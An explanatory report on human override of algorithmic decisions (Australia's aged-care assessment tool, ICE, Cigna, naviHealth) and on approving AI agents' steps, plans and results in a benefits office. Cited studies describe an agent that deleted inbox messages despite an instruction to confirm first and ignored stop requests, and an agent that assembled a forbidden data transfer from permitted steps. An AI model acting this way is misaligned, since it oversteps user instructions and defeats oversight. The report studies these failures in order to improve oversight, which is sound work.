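Blind decisions take a lot of staff time. If each takes 20 minutes, 20 of them a week would take nearly one of the office's 20 officer-days and cover 1% of its 2,000 weekly claims. If the agent gets 2% of claims wrong, the office would find about one error every two and a half weeks. It would need most of a year to get a reasonable estimate of the error rate, and by then the supplier might have updated the model. The office could find errors faster by choosing claims that are more likely to be wrong, as long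 as it adjusts for this when it estimates the overall rate.

These measurements can be used together to interpret an override rate. Suppose the office logs a 1% override rate, estimates from the planted errors that officers catch 25% of mistakes, and estimates from the blind decisions that the agent gets 2% of claims wrong. On an average day the agent makes 8 errors in 400 claims, and the officers catch 2 of them. They override 4 claims in total, so the other 2 overrides must have replaced correct decisions with wrong ones. That leaves 8 tenants with a wrong decision, the same number as if nobody had reviewed the claims.

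## How organisations remove or discourage overrides

An agency may conclude from its records that overrides do no good, as in the housing office where officers corrected two awards a day and spoiled two others. It can then help its officials to choose better, or it can take away their power to override. In November 2025 the Australian government took that power away from the people who assess older Australians for home care. Other public bodies and companies have formally kept an override but made it slow, risky or impossible to use. None of these systems is an AI agent, but the same methods would work on an officer who supervises one.

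### A tool that assessors may not overrule

Support at Home pays for nursing, cleaning, transport and other help for older Australians living in their own homes. An assessor interviews the applicant and enters the answers in a digital form, the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm turns the answers into a classification, which determines how much funding the person gets, and a separate algorithm decides how urgent the case is. A second official, the assessment delegate, then makes the formal decision. The national audit office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the classification algorithm as "rules-based", which means that the same answers always produce the same result.

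Papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law describe how the algorithm works. It starts with what the person can do for herself, then accounts for how well her existing help meets her needs, and finally adjusts for "compounding factors" that make her situation more complex than that of similar people. In October 2025 an official wrote in an internal email that this was "not a black box model". But the official also noted that the legal rules set out only the first two steps and omitted the equations for the compounding factors, so an assessor could not have used the rules to check a classification by hand.

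The department began developing the tool in 2020. In 2022, Flinders University oversaw a small trial in which assessors interviewed actors playing older people. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a departmental official told a Senate inquiry these assessors could override the result. In a national trial that began in April 2023, assessors completed 22,002 assessments, and the department used the data to build the classification system.

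The department asked the consultancy Taylor Fry whether these data were good enough. Taylor Fry based its opinion mainly on a system running alongside human funding decisions, and said it had not examined whether the algorithm could work without a human decision-maker. It thought it prudent to run such a system for a while before letting it affect anyone's funding. Some of the data were also sparse. Fewer than 3% of participants, or about 660 people, had completed each of the questionnaires on incontinence and depression, probably because the others did not meet the criteria for them.

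Support at Home and a new Aged Care Act both took effect on 1 November 2025. The day before, the department issued a revised manual that let assessors override the tool only to recommend residential care or certain short-term programmes, such as care at the end of life. Assessors recommending ongoing home support had to accept the tool's classification, with no exception for First Nations applicants. The rules under the Act set out criteria for each level, and the department restricted overrides because it believed those rules did not allow anyone to approve a level that differed from the tool's result.

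The override function stayed in the software because assessors still needed it for the permitted cases. If an assessor used it to change a classification anyway, the software would prompt them for a reason. The department planned to monitor such overrides and raise them with the assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts. It promised a "supportive and educational approach" while everyone adjusted. But the audit office values those contracts at $1.5 billion over five years, so the organisations had a strong reason to discourage their assessors from making these overrides.

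At the Senate inquiry, the independent senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for if she could not change the result. Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary at the department, answered that the delegate checked that the assessor had filled in the tool properly. "The decision taken by the assessor is to run the algorithm," she said, and to confirm that the answers describe the person accurately. The hearing was probably the one that the Parliament of Australia lists for 1 April 2026 in Canberra.

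On this account, the assessor and the delegate can influence the inputs but not what follows from them. The inputs are also incomplete, because the algorithm does not use the notes that assessors can write in free-text boxes. Atkinson said these notes help the assessor write a support plan once the funding level is known. About 24% of assessments also took place by phone, where an assessor cannot see how someone gets out of a chair.

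An AI agent could read the notes, which would answer one of the senators' complaints. But two assessors might describe the same problem in different words and get different results from the agent. The government had removed the override to get rid of this kind of inconsistency.

### Equal treatment and correct treatment

Greg Pugh, who heads the department's home support division, told the inquiry that under the old system people with similar needs received "vastly different outcomes" depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved about 20–25% of home care packages at level four, the highest level, but in some jurisdictions the share reached 60%. Pugh said that some people were getting more than they needed and that $4 billion in unspent funds had built up. The department has also said that money for aged care is limited, in which case a generous assessor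 in one town leaves less for people in the next.

These figures suggest a problem but do not prove that assessors caused it. A jurisdiction with frailer applicants would have more level-four packages even if every assessor applied the same standard, and people may leave money unspent because no local provider can supply the care. The department could have tested its explanation by having several assessors judge the same applicants independently. The American bail study, in which most judges' overrides made decisions worse, gives the department's case some support.

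But a consistent tool can place everyone with a particular illness one level too low, so that they all go without care they need. If assessors can override the tool, some of these people will get the right level, though which ones may depend on the assessor. The department could have looked for a compromise, for example by letting assessors move a classification by one level if they gave written reasons, and then comparing how often different regions did so.

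Critics argue that the tool does make such mistakes. According to an analysis in the trade publication Aged Care Insite, the tool draws on 11 instruments, each with its own error rate, and the errors compound. If each instrument were right 95% of the time and the result needed all 11 to be right, it would be correct only 57% of the time. The real effect is probably much smaller, because assessors use only the instruments that a case calls for and errors in opposite directions can cancel out. A stronger criticism in the analysis is that no studies show how well these assessments predict which services people later use or how those people fare. According to the analysis, the government removed the override against expert advice.

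Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. The Greens allege in *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) that the algorithm is "consistently underassessing" people, including some with motor neurone disease. Neither group is neutral, because providers earn more when their clients get higher classifications and the Greens oppose the government. The 150 examples can't show how common the errors are, but they do suggest that a fixed formula may fail certain kinds of people, such as those whose illness is rare or getting worse quickly.

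### What reviews and edited answers can fix

A person who disagrees with her classification has 28 days to ask the department to review it. At the hearing, Pugh said that since 1 November 2025 the department had registered about 800 requests to review decisions by assessment organisations. It had finished 181 reviews and reached a different decision in 24, or 13%.

Aged Care Guide gave later figures while the override bill was still before the Senate, so they date from the start of July 2026 at the latest. Reviewers had affirmed 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132. Applicants had withdrawn another 215 requests, and 102 requests had no legal standing. Reviewers had therefore changed or set aside the decision in 24% of the 541 closed cases, or 59% of the 224 left after excluding withdrawn requests and those without legal standing.

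The percentages behind the rise from 13% to 59% may not measure the same thing. Pugh's 181 finished reviews probably included some that applicants had withdrawn, in which case 24% is the fairer comparison. None of these figures is an error rate for the tool, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a wrong result, and some people with wrong results never ask. Reviewers presumably also have to follow the legal criteria for each level, so many of their changes may have corrected an assessor's answers rather than how the algorithm treated them.

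The department had planned in October 2025 to monitor how assessors used the override function, but at the hearing its officials could not say how often delegates had challenged the algorithm's result.

On 29 June 2026 the department introduced a way to change results without allowing overrides. Until then, the software locked an assessment once the assessor finalised it, even if she later noticed a mistake. Under the new process, delegates could send an assessment back for the assessor to edit, then compare the original and new results before making a decision. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* quotes Kathy Eagar, a professor and prominent critic of the tool, who said the change was "not really a fix" and would spare the department from admitting a problem.

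How much this helps depends on where the mistake is. Suppose an assessor forgot to record that a woman has fallen four times in a month. The delegate spots the falls in the notes and the assessor corrects the answer, so the file now describes the woman accurately and she moves up a level. But if every answer was right, the assessor has nothing to correct, even if they still think the level is too low because the woman's illness will leave her unable to walk by the spring.

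She could still change the result by exaggerating an answer. The department had recently begun showing assessors how their answers affect classifications, and the delegate can now see whether an edit has moved the person to a higher one. An assessor who is sure the result is wrong therefore has a motive to exaggerate and a good idea of which answer to change. No source reports that this has happened in Australia, but the American child welfare caseworkers who altered their scores show that it can happen when officials have no honest way to get the outcome they think is right.

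An official override with reasons would at least record the disagreement. If 300 assessors override the tool for people with the same illness, the department can see that the algorithm has a problem with that illness. If they edit their answers instead, the algorithm will appear to work well, and the department may use the edited data to refine it.

### The Ombudsman, the Senate and the bill

On 2 July 2026, the Senate passed the Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill. The Coalition, the Greens and Pocock co-sponsored the bill, and the governing Labor party opposed it. It would allow qualified assessors to overturn a result if they believed the tool had understated a person's needs or priority. Notices would also have to explain how the tool was used, and people assessed since November 2025 could seek reassessment (HelloCare, 2026).

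According to Aged Care Insite, the bill lets assessors correct a result only by raising the classification. This would protect applicants from an assessor who wanted to cut their care, but it would also raise the average award. With a fixed budget, some other people would then wait longer or get less. An override that worked in both directions would cost less but could hurt people who had no complaint about their result.

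Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, reported that the minister, Sam Rae, responded by promising human oversight of contested results through a mechanism the government would design itself. The opposition replied that only legislation could guarantee oversight. According to Aged Care Insite, the bill later stalled after Labor moved to shut down debate. A Senate committee was still calling for a change in the law at the end of November, so assessors had not regained the power by then.

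The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry into automated aged care assessments in April. In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), Australia's Human Rights and Age Discrimination Commissioners welcomed the inquiry and called human oversight essential. The Ombudsman's report was published on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably and that assessors could not replace a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate.

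The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme that raised unlawful debts. The first was that people affected by an automated decision should get a clear explanation and a way to challenge the result, and that anyone should be able to look up the rules and algorithms behind it. The second was that the government should make a body responsible for checking such decisions. The Ombudsman wrote that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". The department had published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman could not yet say whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result.

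In its defence, the department cited the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it had used to adjust the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that these involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. This may explain why Aged Care Guide reported that the algorithm "was never trialled before rollout" even though the department had a trial with 22,002 assessments. Assessors had tried out the questions on a large scale, but the released papers don't show any trial in which the final algorithm set people's funding with no override.

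The Ombudsman's report is strong evidence that assessors lacked an override. The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong, so the report is weak evidence of how many people needed one. The Ombudsman recommended legislation that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation but did not accept it, and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of both algorithms, due in the first half of 2027.

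A month later, the Senate committee's interim report went further than the Ombudsman and recommended that clinicians be able to override the algorithms (Cedar News, *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed*, 2026). According to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026), the committee found that flawed scoring was delaying care and pushing people into hospitals and residential homes too early. Yesil Science points out that an override would not repair the scoring. If the tool underrates people with a certain illness, each of them will still need an assessor who notices and is willing to act.

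### When the law allows discretion and the software does not

In home care, the law stopped assessors from using the software's override function. In Australia's system for unemployed people, the software bypassed the discretion that the law required. The Targeted Compliance Framework penalises jobseekers who miss appointments or fail to meet other obligations, most heavily by cancelling their payments. In 2022 Parliament changed the law so that officials had to use discretion before cancelling, but the agencies did not update their computer system, and it went on cancelling payments automatically.

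The resulting report, *When the Law Is Changed but the System Isn't*, concluded that the cancellations under the amended section were unlawful, according to Austaxpolicy's summary, *Commonwealth Ombudsman finds cancellation of income support payments under Target Compliance Framework*. The cancellations affected 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024. In a 2025 media release, *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF*, the Commonwealth Ombudsman urged all agencies to keep testing whether their automated decisions still match the law. Both agencies responsible accepted the recommendations.

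This is an official finding about what happened and whether it was legal, unlike the claims about Cigna and naviHealth below. It shows that Parliament can create a power to override that nobody can use. An official who has to exercise discretion needs the computer to stop and show her the case before the payment ends. If the cancellation goes through first, she can at best undo it, and by then the jobseeker may have missed the rent.

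An AI agent could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the housing office has told its agent to refuse any claim that arrives more than a month late, and Parliament then allows late claims for good cause. Changing the instruction might take five minutes, whereas changing an old benefits system can take months. But someone still has to notice that the law has changed, find every instruction that depends on it, and make sure the agent pauses wherever the law now requires an official to decide.

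### Taking "release" off the menu

The US immigration enforcement agency, ICE, has used a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment since about 2013 to help officers decide whom to detain while their cases are pending. The tool scores a person's risk of absconding and danger to the public, and it used to recommend either detention or release. Reuters reported in 2018 that ICE had removed the "release" recommendation in 2017, and an ICE spokesman confirmed the change. Officers kept the formal power to release people.

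The change made release harder to justify. An officer who had followed a recommendation to release someone could cite that recommendation if the person later disappeared. After 2017, the officer would have had to explain why they went against the tool. Albright's explanation for the Kentucky bail results, that lenient recommendations reduced judges' liability, would apply here too.

Changing the tool also changes what an override log means. Suppose an officer sees 100 low-risk people and releases 40 of them, the same 40 the old tool would have recommended releasing. Her log would have shown no overrides with the old tool, but with the new one the same decisions appear as 40 overrides. A manager might take that as a sign that she is careless or disobedient.

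The New York Civil Liberties Union sued over detention by ICE's New York office. Using the agency's data, it said that the office had released about 47% of low-risk people before June 2017 and about 3% afterwards. In 2020, a federal judge granted a preliminary injunction against the office's practices, which is a provisional ruling. The tool may have caused little of the fall in releases. The Trump administration also ordered stricter enforcement in 2017, and officers might have detained nearly everyone even if the tool had kept recommending release.

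In the housing office, the staff who configure the agent could do something similar without changing any official's powers. They might let the agent propose "refuse" or "request more evidence" for a late claim, but never "accept". An officer could still accept the claim, but she would have to work out the award and write the notice herself. With 4.2 minutes per claim, she would probably do this only when the tenant's case was overwhelming.

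### Targets, seconds and staff numbers

Some organisations allegedly discourage overrides by how they judge their staff. The company naviHealth, part of the American insurer UnitedHealth, used an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need rehabilitation after leaving hospital. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported, from internal documents and interviews with former employees, that the company had set a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length, down from an earlier target of 3%.

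A target like this can prevent overrides that no rule forbids. Suppose an employee manages 50 patients, each with a predicted stay of 17 days, and the company applies the target to her total. Her patients' predicted stays add up to 850 days, which she may exceed by eight and a half. If she lets one patient who is recovering slowly stay ten extra days, she misses the target unless she sends others home early. She might therefore be free to depart from the prediction in any single case, but not for everyone who needs it.

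UnitedHealth said the algorithm was a guide and did not decide coverage. Patients' families have sued, alleging that the company disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the algorithm's predictions, and that more than 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed. In 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to proceed, but did not decide whether the allegations were true. The 90% figure, even if accurate, would describe only the denials that patients appealed.

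A Senate subcommittee found in 2024 that the insurer's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. But this does not show that the targets or the algorithm caused the rise.

The insurer Cigna used a simpler system that compared each treatment with a list of approved diagnoses and flagged claims that did not match. A company doctor then had to sign off on each denial. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023, based on company records, that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor described approving denials in batches, without opening the patients' files.

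At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take doctors 100 hours. At the housing office's 4.2 minutes per claim, they would take 21,000 hours. A doctor who spends about a second on a claim cannot have compared it with a medical record, so for these claims the power to reject the denial was of no practical use. Cigna disputed the reporting, saying that the system sped up payment for routine procedures and that the review took place after treatment, so nobody lost care. Patients could still have ended up with the bill. The reports do not show how many of the denials were wrong, and denials based on a simple mismatch of codes may be right most of the time.

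Public agencies can reach the same point by losing staff. In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas of the US Agriculture Department called a human in the loop "untenable", citing a lack of resources rather than poor human judgement. That is only one official's opinion, but losing staff does leave less time for each review. If one of the housing office's four officers leaves and the office cannot replace her, the others have 3.15 minutes for each claim instead of 4.2. If a second leaves, they have 2.1. At some point the officers will no longer have time to open the tenancy agreement, even though nobody has decided to end human review.

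Rojas's answer was to let AI agents work and report back. If an agency cannot review everything, this is more honest than keeping an approval step that nobody has time to perform. The agency should then say openly that its officials do not check each decision, and give them enough time to review the cases they do see.

### Who can lift each restriction

The remaining method is paperwork. The Australian tool prompts assessors for a reason only when they override it. The rules in Poland's job centres also made overrides difficult. Reasons are useful because an agency can't learn from its officials' disagreements without them. But if writing them takes eight minutes, a housing officer who overrides one award loses the time to handle about two other claims. An office could reduce the writing time by asking for only a few words and a link to the document that shows the mistake.

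The table compares the methods. Some of the people in the right-hand column work far from the official whose override they control.

| Method | Example | What the official can still do | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal bar | Home care classifications in Australia | Check the answers and correct mistakes in them | Parliament, and the ministers responsible for the rules |
| Missing function | Automatic cancellation of Australian jobseekers' payments | Try to undo the decision after it takes effect | The agencies that run the software, and any supplier that has to change it |
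| Narrowed options | US immigration detention tool without "release" | Choose the missing option and justify it alone | The agency's leaders, and the staff who configure the tool |
| Too little time | Cigna's reported reviews, and the staffing shortage Rojas describes | Sign off without reading | Managers who set workloads, and whoever sets their budget |
| Targets | The alleged limits on departures from predictions at naviHealth | Depart from the prediction in a few cases | Managers |
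| Burden of giving reasons | The prompt in the Australian tool | Override after extra work | Managers who write the procedure, and the designers of the form |

Some of these methods are much easier for outsiders to discover than others. Anyone can read a law that forbids overrides, and senators did so within months. But reporters learned of the naviHealth targets and the Cigna review times from internal records and former employees. An auditor who had read only the law and the manual would have concluded that Cigna's doctors had all the power they needed.

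Lifting one restriction may also reveal others. If the Australian bill became law, an assessor could raise a classification she thought was too low. The software might still prompt her for a reason, and her employer would still depend on a contract with a department that regarded overrides as a source of inconsistency. She would also have other people to see, as about 113,150 Australians were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, for an average of 53.5 days.

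## Approving an agent's steps, plans and results

The Australian tool gives an assessor one result, which she can accept or try to change by correcting her answers. An AI agent takes a series of actions, so a person can approve or refuse its work before it starts, at any step, or at the end. Most evidence on how people use these opportunities comes from programmers, who were the first to work with agents in large numbers.

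### How approval works in current products

Permission rules set in advance whether the software allows a type of action, blocks it or asks a person. In the housing benefit office, the rules might let the agent read documents without asking, make it ask before it sends an email, and never let it change a tenant's bank details.

The software around the model has to enforce these rules, because a model may not follow a written instruction. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

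When a rule is set to "ask", the software pauses and shows a person the request. If she approves, the action goes ahead; if she refuses, the model receives the refusal and may look for another way to finish the task. Recent models seem to comply with a refusal that comes in time. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) tested three of them on simulated customer service for a shop, with 100 approval points each. None of the models carried out an action after a refusal, and they completed between 96 and 100 of the approved actions.

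A second model can approve some actions in place of a person. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has an "auto mode" that sorts actions into three tiers, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Harmless actions, such as reading a file, go ahead automatically, as do edits inside the programmer's own project, which the programmer can review later. A second model checks everything else. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking a person. In August 2026, Anthropic began making this mode the default for individual and team subscribers.

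Some agents also present a plan before they begin. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a user study, let people add, delete, edit or split the steps of an agent's plan and then take part in carrying it out. While an agent is working, a person can interrupt it, or it can stop to ask a question. At the end, the finished work, such as a draft award, waits for someone to approve it.

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The agents tended either to request approval very often or to rely on automatic review that users could barely see or control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode requested approval for every action that its permission settings covered, and the researchers found no way to approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a web browser, had no permission settings for the browser.

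### One claim through 12 actions

The table traces the claim in which the housing office's agent misreads a rent of £650 as £560. In this example, the office checks identity against its own records, and the earnings database belongs to another agency.

| The agent's next action | What a refusal at this point achieves | What has already left the office |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4. Open the application, check the tenant's identity, read the tenancy agreement, read the payslips | An officer handles the claim by hand | Nothing |
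| 5. Query the earnings database | The other agency does not receive the tenant's details | Nothing |
| 6. Look for another claim at the same address | The agent does not open a flatmate's file | The tenant's details |
| 7. Email for a missing document | The tenant does not get an unnecessary request, perhaps with a deadline | The tenant's details |
| 8–10. Test eligibility, calculate the amount, write the notice | The officer can correct the rent before anyone relies on it | The tenant's details and the email |
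| 11. Send the notice | The officer can still correct the award before the tenant sees it | The tenant's details and the email |
| 12. Order the payment | The money stays in the office, but the tenant has a notice promising it | The notice as well |

After action 12, the officer can only try to recall the payment or top it up. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that rolling back an agent's work may be impossible once the agent has done something irreversible. A tenant who was paid too little can get the missing £90 later, but not in time for rent that was already due.

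*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a human in the loop has no meaningful control if she gets the wrong evidence or arrives after the consequential change. Here, the changes that matter most to the tenant come at actions 11 and 12. An officer who first sees the claim at action 12 is too late to prevent a misleading notice. The office could avoid this by holding both the notice and the payment until she approves them.

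It could also skip approval for actions that only read or calculate. If officers approved only the database query, the email, the notice and the payment, they would have at most 1,600 requests a day instead of 4,800, and 63 seconds for each instead of 21. If they approved the notice and the payment together, and didn't review the query or the email, they would again have 4.2 minutes per claim. But the agent could then send the tenant's details to the wrong agency, or a confusing email to the tenant, before any officer had looked at the claim.

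### Why single steps are hard to judge

At action 3, the officer would see a request to read the tenancy agreement. The request is fine, and the agent misreads the rent only after she approves it. At action 9, she would see a request to calculate an award from a plausible rent of £560. She could catch the mistake only by comparing that figure with the tenancy agreement, which the agent read six actions earlier.

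*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar problem. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copies the raw invoices into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems fine to anyone who does not know how the agent made the file. In the housing office, the agent might ask to email a landlord about a missing page, with an attachment that also contains the tenant's payslips.

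The researchers had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about such requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
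| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show what the action would lead to | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Showing people more information clearly helped. Arranging it better may also have helped, but with only 20 people per screen, the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. The better arrangement made no difference when a violation depended on a link through several earlier steps, as people approved 7 of 30 such requests on each of those two screens.

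An officer with 21 seconds per request has time to read only the short description, and people shown that screen approved more than half of the unsafe requests. At the volunteers' speed, checking 4,800 requests a day on the best screen would take about 44 hours, and the four officers together have 28. Professionals might be faster, but they would also have to stay alert when far fewer than half of the requests contain errors.

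### Approval fatigue

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of requests for single actions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post put the figure at 93%. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate, like a low override rate, does not show that people have stopped reading them.

Anthropic's experiment with planted commands is better evidence. An outside research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of this drop may be because people who click through requests quickly are more likely to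 reach 50.

In the housing office, each officer would get 1,200 requests a day if she had to approve every action. At 21 seconds each, she would reach her fiftieth request in less than 18 minutes.

Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught only six of the commands it let through, so 110 of the 1,053 got past both. Anthropic sells the product and benefits if customers let it run without interruption. The testers also had no project of their own to protect, so they may have been less careful than people at work. Still, the testers caught so few commands that it is hard to argue that asking people to approve every action keeps them in control.

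Moving the requests to a central team would not solve the problem either. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025), an interview study, concludes that agents produce too many events for separate governance teams to follow up on each one. Much of the responsibility therefore has to move to the departments that use the agents, which in a benefits agency means the officers and their managers.

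### Rules that pass the decision back

Standing rules should reduce the number of requests. Yan tested them on 113 people from outside the software industry, who probably resemble benefits officers more than programmers do. Each person supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

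People who had to approve every action spent an average of about eight seconds on each and blocked 60% of the unrequested ones. A second group decided only the ten actions that an AI reviewer had referred to them. These included all seven unrequested actions, of which the group blocked 54%. A third group wrote their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions.

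The rules did little because people mostly put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Those who had chosen "never" did not see such requests, so the people still deciding may have been more permissive. But that cannot explain why the group as a whole blocked the least. People in the group may have been less careful because they thought their rules already protected them. Yan also recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, so the groups may have differed from the start.

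People in all three groups said they felt highly in control, so the office would learn little from asking officers whether they feel in control of an agent. The results also suggest a problem for managers who set "ask" for late claims, because the officer who then has to decide whether there was good cause may have 21 seconds to do so.

### Approving the plan

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. A plan shows where the work is heading before anyone has spent time on it. Anthropic takes the higher rejection rate as a sign that people look at plans more carefully. That seems likely, but many users may just have wanted the work done differently, so the rate doesn't measure how many dangerous or mistaken plans they caught.

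An officer would usually learn very little from the plan for a housing benefit claim, because almost every claim needs the same 12 actions. The agent would also write the plan before reading the tenancy agreement, so the misread rent could not appear in it. Plans are more useful for unusual claims. For example, if a tenant has fled a violent partner who is also the joint tenant, an officer who sees that the agent plans to write to the partner can stop the letter before it reveals anything.

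The agent may also depart from an approved plan. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced programmers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. If the plan is to check the tenant's earnings and the database is down, the agent might use last year's figure instead, and the plan the officer approved would no longer describe the work. The office could have ordinary software compare the agent's actions with the plan and pause the claim when they differ. This would detect a skipped database query but not a misread rent figure, because reading the agreement was part of the plan.

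### Signing off the result

An officer who reviews a finished award can judge the outcome of all 12 actions as a whole. Mitchell and colleagues recommend reviewing related actions together because it helps people evaluate them and reduces interruptions. But the draft notice shows only what the agent put into it. The agent may state a rent of £560 and calculate the award correctly from it, but never open a letter in the file about the tenant's hospital stay.

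People can work hard at a final review and still miss faults. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents whose work contained silent defects, which cause no visible error. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the fault. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. A log of an officer's clicks could therefore show a lot of checking even if the officer never checked the figure that was wrong.

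Combining the three kinds of approval leaves less time for each. If officers in the housing office had to approve both a plan and a result for every claim, they would have about two minutes for each decision. A routine claim probably needs only a final check, with the agent's sources attached, before the notice goes out. Plan approval would be worth the time on the few claims where an early email or database query could do harm.

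### How programmers change their approach

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode became the default. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does before it stops or someone stops it.

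Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch for trouble. They may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or correct it (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). The interruptions show that people were still watching, but these figures don't measure how many mistakes they missed.

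The agent also stopped by itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. Anthropic cautions that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The housing agent that misread the rent would have had no reason to ask, because it had found a usable figure.

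Anthropic argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, and should ask instead whether people can monitor the agent and intervene effectively. The evidence on fatigue supports not requiring approval for every action. Effective monitoring and intervention are harder to apply as a test for benefit claims, because supervising an agent that decides benefits differs in several ways from supervising one that writes software.

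A programmer can run an agent's code to see whether it works, but an officer has no equivalent test for an award. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort than checking code. A programmer also usually chooses the task and suffers if the result is bad, whereas a wrong award harms the tenant. Programmers can often undo an agent's changes, too. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions its models take for business customers and outside developers appear irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The housing office's agent sends an email, a notice and a payment among its 12 actions, and all three are hard to reverse.

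The programmers studied were not typical either. Dhanorkar and colleagues deliberately chose heavy users in well-resourced organisations, and expect other people to find oversight harder. Rystrøm and colleagues add that no existing evaluation accurately measures how well agents perform administrative tasks. Approval fatigue probably carries over to benefits officers, since it depends more on repetition than on the subject of the requests. There is much less reason to assume that officers will become skilled at interrupting the agent, especially if most of its mistakes look like ordinary figures.

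### Does checking mean doing the work again?

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that human review of general-purpose AI is often "conceptually incoherent". They use policing as their example but think the argument applies to other public services.

Older, purpose-built systems do one narrow task, such as calculating a risk score. The official who receives the score has a different task. She adds what she knows about the person and decides whether the score makes sense, without redoing the calculation.

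They also argue that general-purpose AI takes over the official's own analysis. When it summarises a case file or writes an assessment, it produces what she would otherwise have written. To find an error in that text, she has to know the correct analysis already or work it out herself, in which case she did not need the AI's version. If she does neither, she has not really checked the text. A thorough review therefore uses up the time that the AI was supposed to save, so an agency can save time only by relaxing its oversight.

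Reviewers can often find an error without reproducing the analysis, contrary to the claim on which the argument depends. Someone who could not solve a crossword can still confirm that a completed answer fits the clue and the squares. Similarly, an officer can check one figure in an award without working out the rest.

How much this helps depends on how long it takes. Suppose an officer needs 20 minutes to decide a housing claim from scratch. Deciding all 400 claims each day would take 133 hours, or about 19 officers. If she can check the agent's work in 4.2 minutes, four officers are enough. If she needs 12 minutes because she has to read most of the file, the office needs about 12 officers. More thorough checking saves less time, but an office can have some protection and still save some time.

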